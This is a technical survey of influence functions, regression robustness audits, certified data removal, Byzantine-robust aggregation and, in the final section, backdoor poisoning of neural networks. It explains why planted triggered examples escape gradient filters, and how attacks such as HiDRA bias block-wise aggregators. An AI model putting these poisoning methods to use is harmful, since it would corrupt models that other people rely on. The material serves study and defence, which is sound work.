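Suppose each example has a weight cᵢ, and the fitted parameters w minimise Σcᵢfᵢ(w). At the minimum, the weighted gradients sum to zero. If we change one weight slightly, w has to move to keep the sum at zero. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i at the original fit, and let H be the Hessian of the total loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which records the curvature in every direction. Differentiating the condition Σcᵢ∇fᵢ(w) = 0 with respect to cᵢ gives H·(dw/dcᵢ) + gᵢ = 0, and therefore

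dw/dcᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

Deleting a point lowers its weight from 1 to 0. If w kept moving at this initial rate, deleting a set T of points would change the parameters by

H⁻¹ · (sum of gᵢ over T).

This is the influence-function estimate, which doesn't account for the curvature that the deleted points contributed to H. The one-step Newton estimate corrects this by replacing H with the Hessian of the remaining examples, still evaluated at the old fit. For least squares, the Newton estimate is exact, because the loss is quadratic and Newton's method minimises a quadratic in a single step.

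The influence function and the Newton estimate can differ greatly when a point has high leverage. An earlier example had 99 points at x = 0.1, y = 0.1 and one at x = 10, y = 0, which held the slope of the fitted line down to 0.0098. The distant point has a gradient of 0.98. The total curvature is 100.99, so the influence function gives a rise in slope of 0.98/100.99 = 0.0097 when this point is deleted. The Newton estimate uses only the curvature of the remaining 99 points, which is 0.99, so it gives a rise of 0.98/0.99 = 0.99, which is the actual change. For a single point in least squares, the influence function is always too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. Here h is 0.9902 and the factor is 102.

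Both formulas estimate the effect of points that we have already chosen, whereas a spectral bound covers every set of k points at once.

### How the errors grow

The Newton estimate is not exact for other losses, such as the logistic loss. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows how the errors grow with the number of parameters d and the number of deletions k. It studies logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, where k and d are both far below √n. If the k points are chosen at random, the Newton estimate is off by about kd/n² on average, up to logarithmic factors. The influence function differs from the Newton estimate by about (k + d)√(kd)/n².

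The parameters move by about √(kd)/n, so the relative error is roughly √(kd)/n for the Newton estimate and (k + d)/n for the influence function. With a million examples, 100 parameters and one deletion, these errors are 0.001% and 0.01%, both negligible. The difference matters more when d is closer to n. The theorem doesn't apply there, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar upper bounds to hold.

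For the most damaging choice of k points, the Newton estimate's error is about (k² + kd)/n², and the other estimate's is about (k² + √k·d^1.5)/n². The Newton estimate is still more accurate when d is much larger than k, but its advantage disappears once k reaches d.

Earlier error bounds required the loss to be strongly convex everywhere, which logistic regression satisfies only with a ridge penalty λ. The bounds then grow like 1/λ³. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that, with the small penalties that give the best predictions, such a bound gets worse as the data set grows.

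Their own proof needs strong convexity only near the Newton estimate. Suppose the gradient of the remaining loss has length a at the estimate, and the curvature is at least κ everywhere within distance r of it. If a/κ is less than r, the refitted parameters lie within a/κ of the estimate. To see why they can't be farther than r away, consider the straight line from the refitted parameters to the estimate. The slope of the loss along this line starts at zero and never decreases. If the line were longer than r, the slope would rise by at least κr over its last stretch of length r. The slope at the estimate would then be more than a, but it can't exceed the length of the gradient there, which is a.

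The influence function's practical advantage is that its estimate for a group of points is the sum of its estimates for the individual points. Rescaled influence functions keep this property by summing one-point Newton steps. In the earlier example, where ten planted points among 100 lowered the slope from 1 to 0, the influence function predicts that deleting them raises the slope by 0.90, and the rescaled version predicts 0.91. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), which gives 1.01. They prove that with this correction the sum is about as accurate as a full Newton step, for both random and worst-case deletions.

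### Published results that depend on a few observations

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence functions to look for the k points whose removal would most change a single number, such as one regression coefficient. They score each point by its influence on that number. The estimated effect of removing a set is the sum of its points' scores, so the k points with the largest scores in the chosen direction form the set with the largest estimated effect. They then delete that set and refit the model to check whether the predicted change occurs.

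They applied this to several well-known economics studies. The table shows how many observations they dropped to reverse the sign of an estimate. Each estimate is in its study's own units.

| Study and outcome | Original estimate | Observations dropped | Estimate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, business profit | −4.5 | 1 (0.01%) | 0.4 |
| Medicaid in Oregon, not depressed | 0.078 | 123 (0.53%) | −0.005 |
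| Medicaid in Oregon, health good or better | 0.133 | 275 (1.18%) | −0.006 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, spending of ineligible neighbours | 21.5 | 30 (0.70%) | −0.6 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, spending of poor recipients | 33.9 | 697 (6.63%) | −2.6 |

The microcredit trial covered about 16,500 households, and its original estimate was not statistically significant. Dropping 15 households changed the estimate to a significant gain of 7.0, with a standard error of 2.5. In the Medicaid study, most p-values were well below 0.01, but dropping ten people out of about 22,000 made the effect on one count of healthy days non-significant.

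Outliers only partly explain this fragility. The cash-transfer study had already excluded households with very high spending, and its result for ineligible neighbours was still fragile. Broderick and colleagues show that results can also be fragile when the model is correct and the data are ordinary.

Let s be the standard deviation of the points' influence scores after each is multiplied by n. The estimated effect of dropping a fraction ε of the points is s times a factor that depends on the shape of the scores' distribution. By the same argument as for the deletion inequality, this factor is at most √(ε(1 − ε)), or 0.0995 when ε = 1%. It reaches this maximum only if all the dropped points have the same score. For normally distributed scores the factor is 0.0266, so a bound based only on s is almost four times too large.

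The standard error of the estimate is about s/√n. With normal scores, dropping 1% of the data can reverse the sign of an estimate that is up to 0.0266√n standard errors from zero. That limit is 2.7 standard errors when n = 10,000 and 27 when n = 1,000,000. A larger sample makes an estimate more significant without making its sign harder to reverse by dropping a fixed share of the data.

Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping fragile results but treating them as less likely to apply to populations that differ somewhat from the one in the study. The effect may be real but come from a small part of the population.

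### Where the search fails

Refitting confirmed nearly all of the predicted reversals. One exception was in the cash-transfer study, where dropping 92 ineligible households was predicted to produce a significant negative effect, but the refitted estimate of −10.8 (standard error 6.5) was not significant.

The approximation failed worse in a Bayesian model that combined seven microcredit trials. One of the model's parameters measures how much the effect of microcredit varies between countries. On a log scale, its original estimate was −2.3. The approximation predicted that dropping a certain 0.5% of the data would lower it to −4.1, but refitting without those data gave −0.15. The method extrapolates along a straight line, which can be very inaccurate near a boundary, such as zero for a variance. Working with the logarithm didn't solve the problem here.

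The search can also miss sets that would reverse a result. According to Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, this can happen even for least squares, because single-point scores can miss a group's joint effect. So Broderick and colleagues' argument that their approximation would have found a small set if one existed does not always hold. Recomputing the scores after every deletion helps when some points mask others, but the search is still greedy and isn't guaranteed to find such a set.

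Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that two published studies had treated the set from such a search as the smallest possible. One, on voting rights and incarceration, stated that reversing its result would require dropping at least 19% of its 504 observations. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by dropping 28, less than 6%. Part of that gap may be numerical error, because their own version of the same search needed to drop only 33. But in an artificial data set of 1,000 points, the basic search dropped 922 to reverse a sign, and recomputing the scores after each deletion reduced this to 409.

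### Exact answers in simple cases

Finding a few points whose removal reverses a result shows that the result is fragile. To show that it is robust, we need a certificate, a proof that removing fewer than a certain number of points cannot reverse it.

Finding the k deletions that lower the estimated effect the most is easy when a trial only compares a treated group with an untreated one, because the estimate is the difference between two averages. We drop the highest outcomes from the treated group and the lowest from the untreated group, trying every way of dividing k between the two. Freund and Hopkins used this method to solve all seven microcredit trials exactly. The search by Broderick and colleagues had already found the smallest set in five of them, and in the other two it found a set with one more deletion than necessary.

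Regressions with more inputs are harder. Moitra and Rohatgi allow fractions of points to be deleted, and look for the least total deletion that brings one of the d coefficients to zero. If we fix the other d − 1 coefficients, the condition that the weighted gradients sum to zero is linear in the weights, so a linear program can quickly find the most weight we can keep. Searching over the other coefficients is difficult because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with d.

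Moitra and Rohatgi's exact algorithm takes time n^O(d³). Their approximate one takes roughly n^d, as long as no choice of coefficients fits too many of the points almost perfectly. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also proved that the exponent for exact answers must grow at least in proportion to d. Moon reports that OpenAI announced a refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026, so the proof no longer rules out a much faster exact algorithm.

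They tested practical versions of their algorithms on the Boston Housing data, predicting house values from every pair of features. For most pairs, the upper and lower limits on the number of deletions were within a factor of two, and some conclusions held even with half the data removed. Freund and Hopkins ran the same regressions through Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which brought the limits to within 1% of each other in more than 90% of cases. But on the artificial data set with 1,000 points and four inputs, Gurobi could not certify anything in a minute.

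### A spectral certificate for regression

For that data set, Freund and Hopkins obtained a certificate from a spectral bound. It follows the same steps as the general bound on the parameters, but allows for the curvature that deletions remove. First, rescale the inputs so that their average squared component is 1 in every direction. If deleting a fraction ε of the points changes one coefficient by δ, then

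δ ≤ s₁·√(C₁ε) / (1 − √(C₂ε)),

as long as C₂ε is below 1. The terms are:

- C₁ is the squared gradient spread after the rescaling. It equals the squared spectral norm of the rescaled gradient matrix, divided by n.
- C₂ is the largest average fourth power of the rescaled inputs along any direction.
- s₁ converts the result back to the coefficient's original units. It is the square root of that coefficient's diagonal entry in Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ before rescaling.

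The numerator limits the pull of the deleted points. Their gradients, added up and divided by n, have length at most √(C₁ε). The denominator is the least curvature that can remain. The curvature is 1 in every direction at first, and the deleted points can account for at most √(C₂ε) of it. Solving for ε gives the smallest fraction that could cause a change of δ:

ε ≥ δ² / (s₁√C₁ + δ√C₂)².

The artificial data set has independent standard normal inputs, noise with variance 1, and true coefficients all equal to 1. In a very large sample, s₁ = 1, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 3. Moving a coefficient from 1 to 0 would then require deleting at least 1/(1 + √3)², or 13%, of the points. For the actual 1,000 points, the algorithm certified that reversing the coefficient's sign takes at least 102 deletions. The algorithm can't compute C₂ exactly, so it uses an upper limit from the spectral norm of a larger matrix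 with d² entries for each point.

The smallest known set that reverses the sign has 409 points, four times the certified number. On real data the method did worse. In the Bosnian microcredit trial, it certified that at least three deletions were necessary, but the true minimum is 13. For the incarceration study, which has 48 inputs, it certified nothing.

### Bounding only the correction

The spectral bound is loose partly because it limits the pull of the deleted points in every direction, when only one coefficient matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, avoid much of this slack by splitting the effect of a deletion into two parts. The first is the influence-function estimate, whose largest value over all sets of k points is the sum of the k largest scores. Only the second part, the correction for lost curvature, needs a bound.

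After rescaling the inputs as before, but using sums instead of averages, they show that the largest possible change differs from the largest influence-function estimate by at most

A·B / (1 − M).

A limits the total gradient of any k points. M limits the curvature that removing any k points can take away, and B limits how much their removal can change the curvature along the coefficient of interest. Each is a limit on the length of the sum of any k vectors from a given list. Finding the maximum length is the same problem as measuring resilience when the vectors have a mean of zero. Approximating it to within a constant factor would refute the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, so the algorithm computes an upper limit instead.

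A spectral norm gives one such limit, and the inner products between the vectors give another. To compute the second, we add up each vector's k largest inner products with vectors in the list, including itself, then add up the k largest of these totals and take the square root. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the spectral version was better only on artificial data, so they used inner products for all the real data sets.

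If the inputs have thin enough tails and the noise is normal, the upper and lower limits on the change differ by a factor of about 1 + (d + k√d)/n, up to logarithmic factors. With a million points (n), 100 inputs (d) and 1,000 deletions (k), the gap is about 1%, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

Real economic data often contains categories, such as countries or survey waves. A regression represents each category with an input that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Deleting every member of a small category removes all the curvature for that input. M then reaches 1 and the bound becomes infinite, even if the coefficient of interest hardly changes.

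An artificial example shows why this is difficult to fix. One input is 1 for about 1% of the points and 0 for the rest, and deleting any 158 points leaves the sign of the main coefficient unchanged. Rubinstein and Hopkins then change the zeros very slightly, which makes the sign extremely easy to reverse. If we delete the 1%, only these slight changes vary in that input, and the regression can multiply them by an enormous coefficient. A spectral bound varies smoothly with the data, so it gives almost the same answer for both data sets. Because the bound must be valid for the changed data, it can't certify that the sign is stable in the original data.

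A second algorithm, OHARE, handles categories separately. It subtracts category averages from the other inputs and from the outcome, which leaves the coefficient of interest unchanged. It then bounds the effect of deletions within each category, including their effect on the averages, and finds the worst way to divide k deletions among the categories.

| Regression | Points | Inputs | Deletions needed, at least | Smallest known set |
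|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and reported economic growth | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible neighbours, last period | 4,191 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| Cash transfers, poor recipients, last period | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
| Medicaid, health good or better | 23,361 | 18 | 77 | 257 |

Some counts differ from those in the earlier table because the two papers did not run identical analyses. Across all 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins tested, the smallest known set was between 1 and 3.8 times the certified minimum. No earlier method had certified a useful minimum for data with four or more inputs, apart from artificial examples. For the study of democracy and growth, the smallest set whose removal reverses the result contains between 0.7% and 2.8% of the data.

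### Removing someone's data from a trained model

A bound on the effect of deletion is also useful when data must actually be deleted, for example because people have asked a company to remove their data. Retraining from scratch is the safest response but can be slow. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) instead update the model with a single Newton step and bound the deleted data's remaining influence.

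Even when the updated parameters are close to the retrained ones, they can reveal that a removed person was in the training data. Suppose only that person had a certain feature. A model trained without them would give the feature a weight of exactly zero, so any nonzero weight, however small, shows that they were in the data.

Guo and colleagues hide such traces by adding a random linear term b·w to the loss during training. After the Newton step, the gradient of the loss on the remaining data is usually a small vector u instead of zero, as it should be. The updated parameters are exactly what retraining would have given if the random vector had been b − u instead of b. If u is short compared with the typical length of b, an observer can hardly tell the two cases apart. In several of their tests, no outcome could be more than about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other, except with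 a probability of about 0.01%.

The method therefore needs a reliable limit on the length of u. If Δ is the Newton step and X is the matrix whose rows are the remaining inputs, each scaled to have length at most 1, then

‖u‖ ≤ γ·‖X‖·‖Δ‖·‖XΔ‖.

Here ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of X, and γ bounds how fast the curvature of the loss can change (¼ for the logistic loss). The Newton step assumes that each example's curvature is constant, but it can change by up to γ‖Δ‖ over the step. This causes a small error in the gradient of each remaining example, and the spectral norm bounds how much these errors can add up in a single direction. It is the norm of the inputs rather than of the gradient matrix, but it has the same role as in the deletion inequality. For least squares, γ is zero, so u is zero and the removal is exact without any noise.

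The algorithm adds up the limits from successive removals and retrains the model when the total exceeds what the noise can mask. More noise allows more removals but makes the model less accurate. On a million scene photographs, with image features from a network trained on public data, accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining.

On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the bound above was several orders of magnitude smaller than a worst-case bound that doesn't use the data. But it was still far larger than the true length of u, so the algorithm retrains much earlier than necessary. The digits with the largest Newton steps were oddly shaped, while typical 3s and 8s had little effect and were easy to remove.

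The guarantee of Guo and colleagues must hold for every possible data set, however unusual. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) instead lets the guarantee fail on a small share of data sets. On the rest, it must still hold for every group of up to m people who ask for their data to be removed.

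## What does the computation cost, and what do shortcuts lose?

Every round of filtering requires finding the top singular direction of the gradient matrix. For a linear model with 5,000 parameters, this takes about a second on a laptop. For a neural network with a billion parameters, just storing the gradients of 100,000 examples would take 400 terabytes. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, but some of them lose most of the protection.

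### The cost of one round

Power iteration is the standard way to find the top singular direction. We start with a random unit vector v and multiply it by the gradient matrix G, which gives one number for each example. We then multiply those numbers by Gᵀ to get a vector with d entries again, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. Each step multiplies v's component along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the top direction soon dominates.

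In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance was about 100 along the planted direction and at most 1.7 along the others, so three or four steps are enough. If the two largest variances are nearly equal, the iteration is slow to separate their directions, but the filter can use any mixture of the two. Even in unfavourable cases, the iteration finds a direction whose variance is within 10% of the largest in about a hundred steps for 5,000 parameters, or a few hundred for a billion.

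Each step takes about 4nd arithmetic operations and doesn't require forming the d × d covariance matrix. The table compares a large network with the spam filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested, assuming four bytes per number.

| | Spam filter | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,137 | 100,000 |
| Parameters | 5,116 | 1 billion |
| Size of the gradient matrix | 85 megabytes | 400 terabytes |
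| Operations for one step of power iteration | 85 million | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Size of the covariance matrix | 105 megabytes | 4 exabytes |
| Operations to form the covariance matrix | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²³ |

For the spam filter, a hundred steps take about 25 times less arithmetic than forming the covariance matrix. A linear model doesn't need to store G, because each gradient is a number times the example's input.

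For the large network, memory is the main obstacle. A modern graphics processor (GPU) could do the arithmetic for one step in seconds, but the gradients would need more than a thousand times its memory. We can avoid storing them by recomputing them at every step. Each step requires two products. Gv is the rate at which each example's loss changes as the parameters move along v, and multiplying by Gᵀ gives the gradient of a weighted sum of the losses. Each product takes roughly one pass through the training data, so ten steps take about twenty passes. This is far more work than the original training if the model saw each example only once.

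### Filtering workers instead of examples

Distributed training has far fewer gradients to filter, because each worker sends one gradient for all of its data. In the usual setting, which *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) describes, a server sends the current parameters to m workers, such as people's phones. Each worker returns the average gradient on its own data, and the server uses the mean of these gradients to update the model.

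Up to q of the workers are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything. They may know all the data and work together, and the attacker may control different workers in each round. If the server simply averages the gradients, one such worker can ruin the result.

In Chen and colleagues' method, the server divides the workers' gradients into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. The method works even when almost half of the workers are malicious. With N examples in total, d parameters and q malicious workers, the final error in the parameters is of order √(dq/N), compared with √(d/N) when every worker is honest.

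Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, reduced the error to order √(q/N) + √(d/N) by replacing the geometric median with the spectral filter of Steinhardt and colleagues. The first term comes from the filter's usual error, which is the spread of the honest workers' gradients times the square root of the contamination fraction, q/m. Each worker averages N/m examples, so the spread is about σ/√(N/m) and the product is σ√(q/N). With 10,000 parameters, 100 million examples and 100 malicious workers, the geometric median's error is about 0.1 and the filter's is about 0.011, ignoring constants.

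Su and Xu assume that the expected loss is strongly convex. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) also applies a filter to workers' gradients, as part of a method for avoiding saddle points in non-convex problems.

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) covers workers that hold different kinds of data and compute gradients on small random batches. Its filter tolerates just under a quarter of the workers being malicious. Filtering is difficult in many dimensions because a small sample of honest gradients has a large spread. Suppose 100 workers compute gradients for a million parameters, and honest gradients have variance 1 in every direction. Each gradient is then about 1,000 from the mean, so it adds about 1,000²/100 = 10,000 to the sample variance along its own direction. The sample's spread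 is therefore at least 100, although the true spread is 1.

For the same reason, Data and Diggavi's bound on the spread of honest workers' gradients contains a term proportional to d divided by the number of workers. Larger batches shrink this term, but they don't remove real differences between the workers' data.

A spread of 100 is about as large as ordinary sampling error, because the average of 100 clean gradients would also be about 100 from the true mean here. But sampling errors partly cancel over many steps, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every time.

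The theorem also needs many workers to give a useful bound. If 10% are malicious and we allow a safety margin of another 10%, it bounds the chance of failure in one step at about 95% for 100 workers and about 1 in 20 million for 30,000 workers.

With few workers, exact filtering takes little computation, because the server can use GGᵀ, the table of inner products between the centred gradients. GGᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as GᵀG, and the squared entries of its top eigenvector are proportional to the outlier scores. For 100 workers and a billion parameters, computing the table takes about 10¹³ operations, or seconds on a GPU. The server does this only once per training step, because when it removes a worker, it can delete that worker's row and column and centre the table again. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) uses a related filter when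 there are fewer points than dimensions.

The server can read the gradients a piece at a time and add up the inner products, so it doesn't need to hold them all in memory either.

### Projecting the gradients

A random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient from d numbers to k numbers, where k is smaller than d. If k is large enough, the lengths of the gradients and the distances between them barely change.

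Projection can still change the spectral norm a lot. Suppose many gradients have variance 1 along each of 10,000 directions, and we project them to 1,000 dimensions. The total variance stays about 10,000, so each remaining direction has a variance of about 10. The filter has to allow this larger variance, which makes its error limit about three times larger. If we project to k = 100 dimensions instead, the honest gradients have a variance of about 100 in each direction, and the limit is ten times larger than without projection.

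The loss is smaller when most of the variance lies along a few directions. It is also small when k is much larger than the number of gradients, because the inner products then barely change.

*Spectral Sentinel* (2025) instead uses a method called Frequent Directions, which keeps a k × d summary B of the gradient matrix as the gradients arrive. It guarantees that

‖GᵀG − BᵀB‖ ≤ ‖G‖_F²/k,

where ‖G‖_F is the Frobenius norm. After dividing by n, the error in the variance along any direction is at most the total variance divided by k. In the example above, that is again 10 for k = 1,000.

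The projection matrix can be too big to store. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, studied ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters. An ordinary random matrix that halves the dimension of its gradients would take up more than 30 terabytes. They instead used two small random matrices for each layer, one for its rows and one for its columns, which took 70 megabytes and a few milliseconds.

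### Using only some of the parameters

Another shortcut is to look only at the last layer, which has 5,130 parameters in a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes. The deletion inequality still holds for those parameters, but it doesn't limit how far the mean gradient can move in the other 11 million. A malicious worker can send honest values for the last layer and arbitrary values for the rest. Someone who can only plant training examples has less freedom, since all the layers' gradients come from the same example, but an example with a small gradient in the last layer can still have a large one elsewhere.

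When the server uses a random subset of coordinates, the effect on the guarantee depends on how it treats the rest. In Data and Diggavi's version, the server picks k of the d coordinates at random at each step. All workers send only those coordinates and the server updates only those parameters, so an attack on the other coordinates has no effect in that step. As long as k is at least the number of honest workers, the error has the same order as with full gradients, and filtering takes at least d/k times less computation. If each worker picks its own coordinates instead, the bound on the squared error grows by a factor of d/k.

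Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer rule (2021) scores workers on several random subsets of the coordinates, keeps those that pass every time, and averages their full gradients. Using subsets can make an attack harder to detect. Suppose planted gradients raise the variance by 100 along a direction spread evenly over all the coordinates. A random tenth of the coordinates contains a tenth of each planted gradient's squared length, so the extra variance is 10. With a hundredth of the coordinates it is 1, no more than the honest variance. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, also point out that the rule considers only the top direction, so an attack designed for it can still cause a large bias.

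Shestakov and colleagues compared two ways of compressing gradients, random coordinates and random projections, in a test where ten workers trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs. Their defence weights each worker by how well its gradient lines up with one that the server computes from trusted data, so it isn't a spectral filter. With gradients compressed to a tenth of their size, accuracy was about 89% for both methods when all the workers were honest. When six of the ten trained on wrong labels, accuracy was 84% with a random projection and 55% with random coordinates. Real gradients can have much of their length in a few coordinates, which a random subset may miss.

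### Filtering in blocks

A server can also split the parameters into blocks and filter each block separately. This keeps the covariance matrices small, but small biases in each block can add up.

Suppose 1% of the gradients are planted, and each has a component of 10σ along one direction in every block. This adds about 0.01 × (10σ)² = σ² to the variance along that direction, an increase that a filter normally has to tolerate. The planted gradients shift the mean by 0.1σ in each block. The blocks are perpendicular to one another, so the squares of these shifts add, and the total shift across B blocks is 0.1σ√B.

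| Parameters | Blocks of 1,000 | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.3σ |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 100σ |

A filter on the full gradients would easily find this attack. The planted gradients add Bσ² to the variance along the direction that combines all the blocks, and in the last row Bσ² is a million times σ².

With one parameter in each block, the shift grows like √d, as it does for the coordinate-wise median. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) finds that measuring the honest gradients' variation by the spectral norm instead of the total variance can improve the error bound by a factor of up to √d when those gradients vary about equally in every direction.

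According to Lee and colleagues, an attack called HiDRA exploits block-wise filters and causes a bias proportional to √d. These filters are vulnerable because they decide separately in each block which gradients to remove. The server can safely split the arithmetic alone, for example by adding up inner products one piece at a time.

### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen to filter whole gradients quickly. It projects the gradients to about 100 log d dimensions, or roughly 1,250 for a network with 262,000 parameters. In each round, it uses power iteration to find the direction in which the gradients vary most, then removes each gradient with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction.

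RandEigen doesn't need a value for σ, because it stops when the largest variance hardly changes between rounds. It also stops after 2εn rounds, or when fewer than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the gradients remain, so it needs a value for ε.

In the main tests, 20% of the workers were malicious. There were 100 workers for the image tasks and 20 for the language task, which used a BERT model with about 134 million parameters. The block-wise filter used blocks of 1,000 parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

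| Task | Attack | Plain average | Block-wise filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Handwritten digits | HiDRA | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | HiDRA | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences | None | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Sentiment of sentences | HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Against most of the other attacks, the two filters did about equally well. RandEigen kept working with up to 33% malicious workers and failed above that. But none of the attacks was designed to defeat RandEigen. Lee and colleagues think RandEigen defeats HiDRA partly because HiDRA is tuned to the fixed thresholds of other filters, so a different attack might do more damage.

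RandEigen took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the block-wise filters. These times don't show how the methods scale, because they were about the same for BERT as for the image networks, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters and was tested with a fifth as many workers.

The slower methods also formed a covariance matrix for every block. Increasing the block size from 1,000 to 5,000 raised their time from 35 to 263 seconds per step. The table of inner products avoids these matrices and gives exact scores. With 100 workers, it takes less than a tenth of the arithmetic needed to project to 1,250 dimensions. Projection saves work only when there are more gradients than projected dimensions, which is also when it most increases the spread of the honest gradients.

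The proven guarantee is much weaker than the test results. It requires ε, the share of bad gradients, to be below 1/12 and limits the expected bias to √20·(2/ε + 2)σ. For ε = 1%, this is about 900σ, compared with an error of order 0.1σ for the standard filter. If the gradients of a network with 262,000 parameters vary equally in every direction, a typical good gradient is 512σ from the mean, which is less than the bias the bound allows. Lee and colleagues call their bound near-optimal because it doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but it gets worse as ε falls.

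### Using information from outside the current round

Some later methods compare the gradients with a separate reference instead of with each other. *SpectralKrum* (2025), for example, finds the main directions of the server's recent updates and checks whether new gradients fit them. This check depends on the earlier updates being mostly clean.

Shestakov and colleagues use trusted data, which lets their method work even when most workers are malicious. No filter can do this using only the workers' gradients. With gradients compressed to half their size, their method reached 86% accuracy when 60% of workers trained on wrong labels. But accuracy was only 54% when 60% of workers sent malicious gradients that were no farther from the honest workers' mean than honest gradients normally are.

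## Does the method work for neural networks and language models?

Sever's guarantee covers losses of any shape, including those of neural networks, but Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the algorithm only on linear models. For networks, the guarantee is too weak to rule out a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or an odd pixel. Several detectors use the spectral test or per-example gradients. They have removed many backdoors in experiments, but none limits how much influence the remaining data can have.

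### Which steps of the theory fail

The deletion inequality holds for any model, because it holds for any list of vectors. The hard part is relating the mean gradient to the model's behaviour.

Suppose a classifier adds b to its score for a target label whenever the input contains a trigger. An adversary plants 100 examples among 10,000, each with the trigger and the target label, and no clean example contains the trigger. If we ignore all other features, the loss on a planted example is log(1 + e^(−b)), and its gradient with respect to b is −1/(1 + e^b).

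| b | Probability of the target label | Gradient of a planted example | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.12 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.0067 | 0.00004 |

The better the model learns the backdoor, the less deleting the planted examples changes the mean gradient. At b = 5, deleting all 100 of them shifts it by only about 0.00007. In a strongly convex problem, that would mean they had little influence. Here the clean loss is the same for every value of b, so κ is zero and the bound on the parameters is infinite. If we delete the planted examples and continue training, the backdoor stays, but it never appears if we retrain from scratch without them, starting at b = 0.

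In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing, first on clean data and then with 1% of the pictures poisoned. The poisoned pictures had a white square in one corner and the label "coat". At first they had much larger gradients than the clean ones, but most of the difference was gone after 20 passes through the data.

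Sever's experiments on spam also had planted points with zero gradients, but removing other planted points exposed them. Removing some of a backdoor's planted points may not expose the rest, because a network can fit them all at once.

A small excess loss doesn't protect against a backdoor either. Sever's guarantee concerns the expected loss on clean data, which doesn't depend on b if the trigger never occurs there. Even if one clean input in a million contains the trigger and the loss on each of those inputs rises by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001.

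Sever's main assumption, that the clean gradients have no large singular value, can also fail. In a network that sorts images into classes, examples of the same class may have similar gradients, which could produce large singular values even without poisoned examples. The top singular direction would then reflect the classes, and Sever would miss a small group of poisoned examples whose gradients point in another direction.

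*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports that robust optimisation methods of this kind, citing Sever among them, could not reliably find the planted examples when tried on backdoored image classifiers. It gives no figures for this result.

### Testing activations instead of gradients

Tran and colleagues instead applied the spectral test to a network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes for an input. A network that has learned a backdoor has small gradients on the planted examples, but it still has to recognise the trigger, so the trigger should have a strong effect on the activations. Their method works as follows:

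1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the activations of every example at a late layer and subtract the class mean.
3. Find the top singular direction and score each example by its squared component along it, as in Sever.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the adversary could have planted.
5. Retrain from scratch.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images from another class to the target class, each with a small mark as the trigger. The backdoored networks were still about 92% to 93% accurate on ordinary images. The table shows a few of the results, with a cleanly trained network's error on the same marked images in the last column.

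| Target class | Images planted | Attack success | Planted images left after filtering | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

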